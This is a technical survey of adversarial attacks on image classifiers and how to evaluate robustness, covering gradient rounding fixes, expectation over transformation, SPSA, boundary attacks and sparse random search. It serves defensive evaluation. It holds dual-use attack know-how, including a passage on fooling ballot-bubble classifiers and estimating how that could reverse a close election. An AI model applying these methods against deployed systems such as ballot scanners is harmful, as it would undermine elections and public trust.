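Reverse Adversarial Perturbation, an attack by Qin and colleagues that raises the lowest loss near the picture, fits the flatness explanation poorly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its loss slope was 0.065, compared with 0.349 for variance tuning, yet the two attacks transferred almost equally well, at 79.6% and 79.3%. PGN had a steeper slope than Reverse Adversarial Perturbation, at 0.100, but reached 89.4%. Reverse Adversarial Perturbation used 3,100 gradients, so lack of computation can't explain its weaker result.

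PGN's penalty is more direct evidence because it changes the attack while keeping the noise. It improved transfer by about six points, which suggests that seeking flatness has some benefit. But the penalty also changes where the attack measures gradients, and Wu and colleagues found that averaging over nearby points makes the surrogate's gradient more like the target's. The extra transfer could therefore come from better gradient directions. Flatness could be a by-product, because an attack that climbs a smoothed loss tends to end on broad maxima.

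Flatness alone explains the results of the two newer methods even less well. Qiu and colleagues move their copies toward points with lower loss, while gradient-guided sampling moves its copies toward points with higher loss. Raising the loss at the low points should do more to flatten a neighbourhood, yet attacks using gradient-guided sampling transferred better from ResNet-50 and about equally well from Inception-v3. The gradient-guided sampling paper attributes its advantage partly to a higher loss at the maximum, and says that PGN sacrifices some of that loss for flatness.

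A high loss could also confound Qiu and colleagues' correlations. They checked that every example fooled the surrogate, but not that the examples had equal surrogate losses. Comparing flat and steep examples with the same surrogate loss would be a better test. Ge and colleagues, like Qiu and colleagues, acknowledge that they have no adequate theory of why flatness should improve transfer.

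## How can one tell which stalled attacks noise will rescue, and what rescues the others?

Noise helps an attack that is climbing toward the wrong class, but does little for one whose gradient has rounded to zero. Both failures make the measured robust accuracy too high. An evaluator has to notice that the attack has stalled and find out why before choosing a remedy.

### Results that a sound attack can't produce

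A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, because it allows every picture that a smaller budget allows. If the budget covers the whole range of pixel values, an attacker can turn any picture into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero for any model that predicts more than one class. An attack has therefore failed if accuracy rises as the budget grows, or stays above zero when the budget covers the whole range.

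Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found both signs in undefended models that classify whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained some models on clear marks only and others on ambiguous marks as well, then ran Auto-PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. They compared cross-entropy with the CW loss, which is the gap between the two logits. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent.

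| Model and training marks | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, clear | Logit gap | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, clear and ambiguous | Logit gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
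| VGG-16, clear and ambiguous | Logit gap | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |

With cross-entropy, the first model looks perfectly robust even when the attacker can replace the whole picture, and the second looks almost four times as robust at 16/255 as at 4/255. With the logit gap, accuracy never rises as the budget grows, and it ends at zero on all six architectures tested. It is worth testing several large budgets because, on VGG-16, cross-entropy brings accuracy to zero at 64/255 but fails again at the full range.

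Passing these two tests doesn't prove that an attack is good. In the two-pixel example, PGD moves toward the dog corner at every budget. It first succeeds there at an ε of about 0.111 and keeps succeeding at larger budgets, so its results look normal. But the frog corner fools the model at an ε of 0.091, and PGD misses it at every budget between those two values.

A gradient-free attack can expose this kind of failure. An attacker who can compute gradients has more information than one who can't, so a gradient-free attack shouldn't break many more images than a gradient attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a case where one did, among attacks that may change only a few pixels but may change them to any value. The CIFAR-10 model had been trained against one such gradient attack. With 20 pixels to change, the better of two versions of that attack left 75.0%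 of images unbroken, while a gradient-free random search left 35.2%.

Another check is to give the attack more steps. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack hasn't finished, and the reported figure is too high by an unknown amount. Even strong attacks can fail this check. In the same paper, extending one attack from 10,000 to 23,000 steps lowered accuracy on another model from 58.0% to 55.3%. If accuracy stays flat, that is only weak evidence that the reported figure is right, because an attack whose gradient is zero also gains nothing from more steps.

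### Looking at the picture where the attack stopped

The final picture and its gradient usually narrow down the cause. The table lists what an evaluator might find there.

| What the evaluator finds | Likely cause | Would noise help? |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is exactly zero and the logits are far apart | Rounding | Hardly, until the loss is fixed |
| The gradient is large, but every pixel is at its limit | A local maximum | Possibly, by moving the attack toward another class |
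| Steps change the loss far less than the gradient predicts, or lower it | A jagged surface | Yes, if the attack averages over enough noisy inputs |
| The same picture gives different outputs on different runs | A random defence | No, more noise makes the gradient harder to estimate |
| The logits barely change anywhere in the box | The model may be robust | No |

An evaluator can separate the first two cases by recording the largest gradient component at each step, as Mahmood and colleagues did for 20 steps of PGD. On the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles. On the version also trained on ambiguous marks, it was zero for 179 of 1,000 clear bubbles (17.9%), close to the 16.8% that survived at the smallest budget. Gradients rounding to zero at the original picture can't explain why more bubbles survived at larger budgets.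 Auto-PGD's first steps, which are as wide as the box, may have carried other bubbles into regions where the softmax is saturated.

For the second case, one test that needs little compute is to attack about a hundred of the surviving images again, once toward each wrong class. If some of these runs succeed, the original attack was stuck on one class, and output noise or conjugate gradients may help too. If none succeeds, noise that mainly reshuffles the classes is less likely to help. This is an inference from the few models on which noise made a large difference, such as Ding and colleagues', where attacks improved by reaching different classes.

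### Rounding: compute the loss from rescaled logits

Mahmood and colleagues traced one zero gradient by hand. The two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of about 98, so the wrong class should have had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Their computation returned zero, as it would on hardware that discards the smallest values. A similar-looking mark with a gap of about 37 had a nonzero gradient.

Random starts are an unreliable fix, because the gradient can still be zero after the first step. Output noise doesn't restore it either.

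Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, instead keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits before the softmax:

L = CE( t · z / Δ, y )

Here Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, and the attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After rescaling, the gap is always t. An earlier version of this loss fixed t at 1. The new version chooses t at every step to minimise the rounding error relative to the gradient.

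For a correctly classified picture, the part of the gradient that closes the gap is proportional to

g(t) = (t / Δ) · (1 − p₁)

where p₁ is the top class's probability after rescaling. The worst-case rounding error is roughly fixed, at 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, so the relative error is smallest where g is largest. If t is too large, p₁ approaches 1 and g vanishes. If t is too small, the factor t/Δ shrinks the gradient. With two classes, setting the derivative of g to zero gives t = 1 + exp(−t), or t ≈ 1.28. With ten classes, nine of them tied for second place, the best value is about 2.1.

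The table shows the percent accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models after 100 steps with each loss. GAMA-PGD is an earlier attack that works with softmax probabilities and doesn't rescale the logits. AutoAttack uses far more computation than the others.

| Model | Cross-entropy | CW | GAMA-PGD | Rescaled, t = 1 | Rescaled, best t | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12 | 40.07 | 79.69 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
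| Carmon and colleagues | 61.60 | 60.47 | 59.82 | 59.73 | 59.70 | 59.53 |
| Ding and colleagues | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.07 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |

On Atzmon and colleagues' model, whose cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every pixel, rescaling lowered accuracy by 39 points, almost as far as AutoAttack did. On every other model tested, rescaling improved on cross-entropy by less than four points.

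The smaller gains more likely come from changing how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient than from rounding, though Yu and colleagues attribute them to rounding as well. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, then 1 − p₁ is 0.1, and rounding changes it by less than one part in a million. GAMA-PGD also achieved nearly the same gain on Carmon and colleagues' model without rescaling, but it failed on Atzmon and colleagues' model, where rounding does matter.

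The choice of t matters little for the same reason. With two classes, the best t makes g only 4% larger than t = 1 does, and rounding is negligible at either value. The two versions never differed by more than 0.2 points on any model tested.

The best single loss still left the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' model seven points higher than AutoAttack did, so attacking this model effectively takes more than a better-scaled gradient. On a similar model from the same team, noise and conjugate gradients had both produced unusually large gains.

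### Many outputs at once: reweight the gradient

An image segmentation model labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian. An attacker wants to change as many labels as possible. The usual loss averages the cross-entropy over all pixels, which directs much of the attack's effort at pixels that are already mislabeled.

The weight on a pixel's true-class logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of the true class. Its size is 0.99 for a pixel that is already misclassified with p = 0.01, but only 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9. The attack therefore pushes about ten times as hard on the label it has already changed, even though pushing further gains nothing.

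Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replace each pixel's cross-entropy with

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

This approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q), so for q below 1 the labels that are already wrong count for less. At q = 0, the loss is 1 − p and the two weights become 0.0099 and 0.09, so the attack pushes nine times as hard on the label that is still correct as on the one that is already wrong.

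A lower bound on the gradient's length peaks at

p* = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

which gives a rough guide to where each q directs the attack. The peak is at 0.8 for q = −3, at 0.5 for q = 0, and at 0.33 for q = 0.5. No fixed q was best for every dataset, model and budget, so Matyasko and colleagues start with a negative q and raise it to 1 during the run. The attack first works on confident, correct labels and later on those closer to changing.

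A schedule chosen on separate validation images had the best average rank across three datasets of photographs when compared with five other segmentation attacks, at 300 steps each. Average rank doesn't show how large the improvement was.

This remedy wouldn't help PGD on an ordinary classifier. With only one label per picture, p^(1−q) multiplies the whole gradient by the same positive number, which doesn't change a sign step. The reweighting matters only when the gradient sums contributions from many outputs.

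### Random defences: average the noise away

Some defences add randomness themselves, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount before classifying it. An attacker then gets a different gradient each time they query the same picture. If they follow the gradient from a single random draw, the resulting picture may fool the model only on that draw.

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which maximises the average loss over the defence's random choices r:

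max over δ of E_r[ L(x + δ, y; r) ]

In practice, the attack averages the gradient over N independent draws of r and steps along the result. This resembles input smoothing, except that the attacker samples the defence's own randomness instead of choosing a noise distribution.

Suppose the slope for some pixel averages 1 across draws, with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is roughly normal, one draw gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 25 draws reduces this to 16%, and averaging 100 reduces it to 2%. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of draws. Adding more noise to the gradient would increase the number needed for the same accuracy.

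A random defence can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Suppose the defence misclassifies an unaltered picture on 1% of draws. An attack that checks the prediction at each of 100 steps, and stops at the first mistake, would appear to succeed 63% of the time without changing the picture. Re-testing the final picture on fresh draws avoids this error.

Printing and scanning can also add random noise that hinders an attack, even when nobody intends it as a defence. Mahmood and colleagues printed altered blank bubbles, scanned them, and passed the scans through a denoising network. With an ε of 16/255, all six models misread every altered bubble before printing. After printing and scanning, two models read every bubble correctly, and the other four had accuracies of 96.2%, 84.4%, 13.6% and 0%.

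The attack had ignored both the printing noise and the network that removes it. The obvious next attack would average over simulated prints and scans and include that network in the gradient. The remaining successes could still matter in a close election. The researchers calculate that if the margin is 2% and 12% of voters leave the race blank, misreading a tenth of the altered bubbles could reverse the result.

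### Useless gradients: borrow them, estimate them or avoid them

If a model's gradients point the wrong way, an attacker can sometimes use a surrogate model's gradients instead. For example, adversarial images made on an ordinary model usually fooled the classifier trained by reinforcement learning. This approach takes little effort if a similar model is available, but its failure is weak evidence of robustness, because the two models may have different weaknesses.

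An attacker can also estimate a gradient from the loss alone. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, changes all the pixels at once in a random direction v, made up of +1s and −1s, and measures the loss on both sides:

ĝ = v · [ L(x + cv) − L(x − cv) ] / (2c)

The attack averages this estimate over many directions. Because it compares pictures some distance apart, it can detect a trend across small ripples or abrupt jumps that make the computed gradient useless. The distance c must be larger than the ripples but small enough that the trend still applies.

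Each direction takes two queries and provides little information. For a smooth CIFAR-10 model, whose input images have 3,072 pixel values, an estimate averaged over 100 directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.18 with the true gradient. Reaching 0.5 takes about 1,000 directions, or 2,000 queries. Changing one pixel value at a time would give nearly the exact gradient but take 6,144 queries per step.

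SPSA doesn't fix a saturated loss, because its gradient estimate is zero when the computed cross-entropy is exactly zero at both perturbed points. Any gradient-free attack used to check a gradient attack should therefore use a loss that still varies, such as the gap between logits.

Random search proposes a change, measures the loss, and keeps the change if the loss improves, all without estimating the gradient. Square Attack, which broke Xiao and colleagues' jagged defence, works this way. Random search usually needs thousands of queries per picture, many of them to test changes that the attack then rejects.

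Boundary-based attacks need even less information, because they can work from the predicted class alone. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) surveys earlier attacks, including the Boundary Attack, which adds random noise until the model is wrong. The attack then walks randomly along the boundary between right and wrong answers to find a smaller change that still causes an error.

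HopSkipJump, a later version, estimates the boundary's direction instead of moving at random. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search, which narrows the position to about a thousandth of the original distance in ten queries. It then tries small random moves from that point and averages their directions, after reversing those that lead back to a right answer.

An attack that uses only the predicted class is unaffected by misleading confidence values, and the loss of information is modest. At a smooth boundary, a direction estimated from 100 random moves has a cosine of about 0.14 with the best direction, compared with 0.18 for one estimated from SPSA's 100 pairs of loss values. The main difficulty is that the attack starts from a large change to the input and succeeds only if it can shrink that change to fit the budget.

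### Can a general-purpose optimiser do better?

Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven global optimisers as attacks. One was a classical evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates a population of candidate changes. Four were versions of differential evolution, which creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. The other two were the Grey Wolf Optimizer and a method called INFO. Each optimiser kept 500 candidates and ran for up to 500 rounds, or up to 250,000 queries per run.

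The targets were undefended models, a small network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. With an ε of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), no optimiser fooled the CIFAR-10 model on more than 5.2% of pictures, and none fooled the ImageNet model at all. With an ε of 0.2 (51/255), the evolutionary algorithm reached 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and several optimisers reached 100% on ImageNet, but this ε is more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

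The tests didn't include a gradient attack, and PGD usually fools undefended models within a few steps, so these results give no reason to prefer a global optimiser when gradients are available. The success rates rise in steps of 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 points on ImageNet, which implies that the tests used only 77 and 20 images, so small differences between the optimisers mean little.

The optimisers may also have done less searching than the query limit allowed. In the CIFAR-10 runs without a penalty on the size of the change, every success was recorded at the first count. The starting candidates are random, so random noise seems to have fooled the classifier on these pictures before any optimisation. Adding a small penalty raised most success rates, and successes came later. Zarzecki and Arabas credit the penalty with guiding the candidates, but a penalty on size does not by itself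 reward misclassification, so this result still needs explaining.

Zarzecki and Arabas also tried to show that the attack problem has many local optima. They ran a simple local search from up to 1,000 random seeds per picture. The search changed one pixel value at a time, keeping changes that didn't lower the objective, until the picture was misclassified. It then shrank each change as far as it could. The runs ended with different changes, which they take as evidence of many optima.

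The search stops when it crosses the decision boundary, not when it reaches a maximum, so different endpoints don't prove that the loss has several maxima. Suppose a linear model has two classes and ten pixels, each of which can close a third of the gap between the logits. Changing any three pixels is enough to reach the boundary, so the search could finish in 120 ways, even though the loss has only one maximum in the box of allowed perturbations. The loss of a deep network may well have several maxima, but this would need a different test.

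### Random proposals, judged by the loss

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces a better way to combine gradients with randomness, called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). The attack may change k pixels of an image to any colour. The gradient is unreliable for such large changes because it predicts the effect of small ones. The faster the gradient varies, the larger the error.

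GRS starts with k random pixels in random colours. At each step it does the following:

- It removes some of the changed pixels, favouring those that the gradient marks as least useful.
- It adds the same number of new pixels, favouring those that the gradient marks as most promising, and sets each colour channel to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign.
- It measures the loss and keeps the swap only if the loss has improved.
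- If it rejects the swap, it doesn't propose those pixels again until it has accepted another swap or is running out of pixels to try.

The attack swaps many pixels at first and fewer later. It chooses each new pixel with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the pixel's gradient score in standard deviations above the mean. The choice is almost uniform when the temperature T is high, and closely follows the score ranking when T is low. A pixel eight standard deviations above the mean is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as an average one at T = 4, and about 3,000 times as likely at T = 1.

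The next table shows how the temperature for new pixels affected attacks on two robust ImageNet models. The figures are the percentage of images left unbroken with k = 50, measured on the images used to choose the settings.

| Choice of new pixels | Salman and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Wong and colleagues, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| T = 4 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| T = 1 | 13.0 | 11.0 |

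Following the gradient loosely was slightly better than ignoring it, and following it closely was much worse. The prediction was often wrong for the pixels with the highest scores. On Wong and colleagues' model, the top 0.1% should have reduced the margin by 0.079 on average, but they increased it by 0.053. The gradient was a better guide to which pixels to remove, so GRS uses T = 1 for removals.

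The main experiments compared GRS with the two kinds of attack it combines: Sparse-PGD, which follows the gradient and accepts every step, and Sparse-RS, which proposes random pixels and colours but accepts only improvements. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent. The Sparse-PGD figures are for the better of its two versions.

| Model | k | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | GRS | GRS accepting every step |
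|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 26.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 | 43.7 |

The acceptance rule mattered most. Accepting every step left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken across the models tested. In a slightly simpler version of GRS, removing the gradient but keeping the acceptance rule weakened the attack by only 1.3 to 5.9 points on five CIFAR-10 tests.

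A calculation in the paper shows why acceptance matters so much. Suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack needs ten of them among the 20 it may change. If the gradient carries no information about which pixels help, an attack that accepts every step will succeed about once in 70 million steps. One that proposes pixels uniformly but accepts only improvements needs about 300 steps, because it keeps the helpful pixels it finds.

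The usual standard for these attacks combines two runs of Sparse-PGD with one of Sparse-RS. GRS came within one point of that combination, or beat it, in 17 of 18 main tests, and was significantly stronger in eight. It used three units of computation per image, while the combination can use up to seven. The exception was Sehwag and colleagues' model, on which GRS was weaker, reaching 6.4% against the combination's 4.7%.

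It remains unexplained why gradient-based choices helped GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the model trained against Sparse-PGD, where the gradient's ranking of new pixels was worse than chance.

The acceptance rule suits attacks that make large moves but could hurt one that takes small steps. In the two-pixel example, noise rescues PGD by sending it backward through pictures with a lower loss before it reaches the frog corner. An attack that rejected every such step would stay at the dog corner unless it proposed a direct jump to the frog corner, which it would accept because the loss is higher there.
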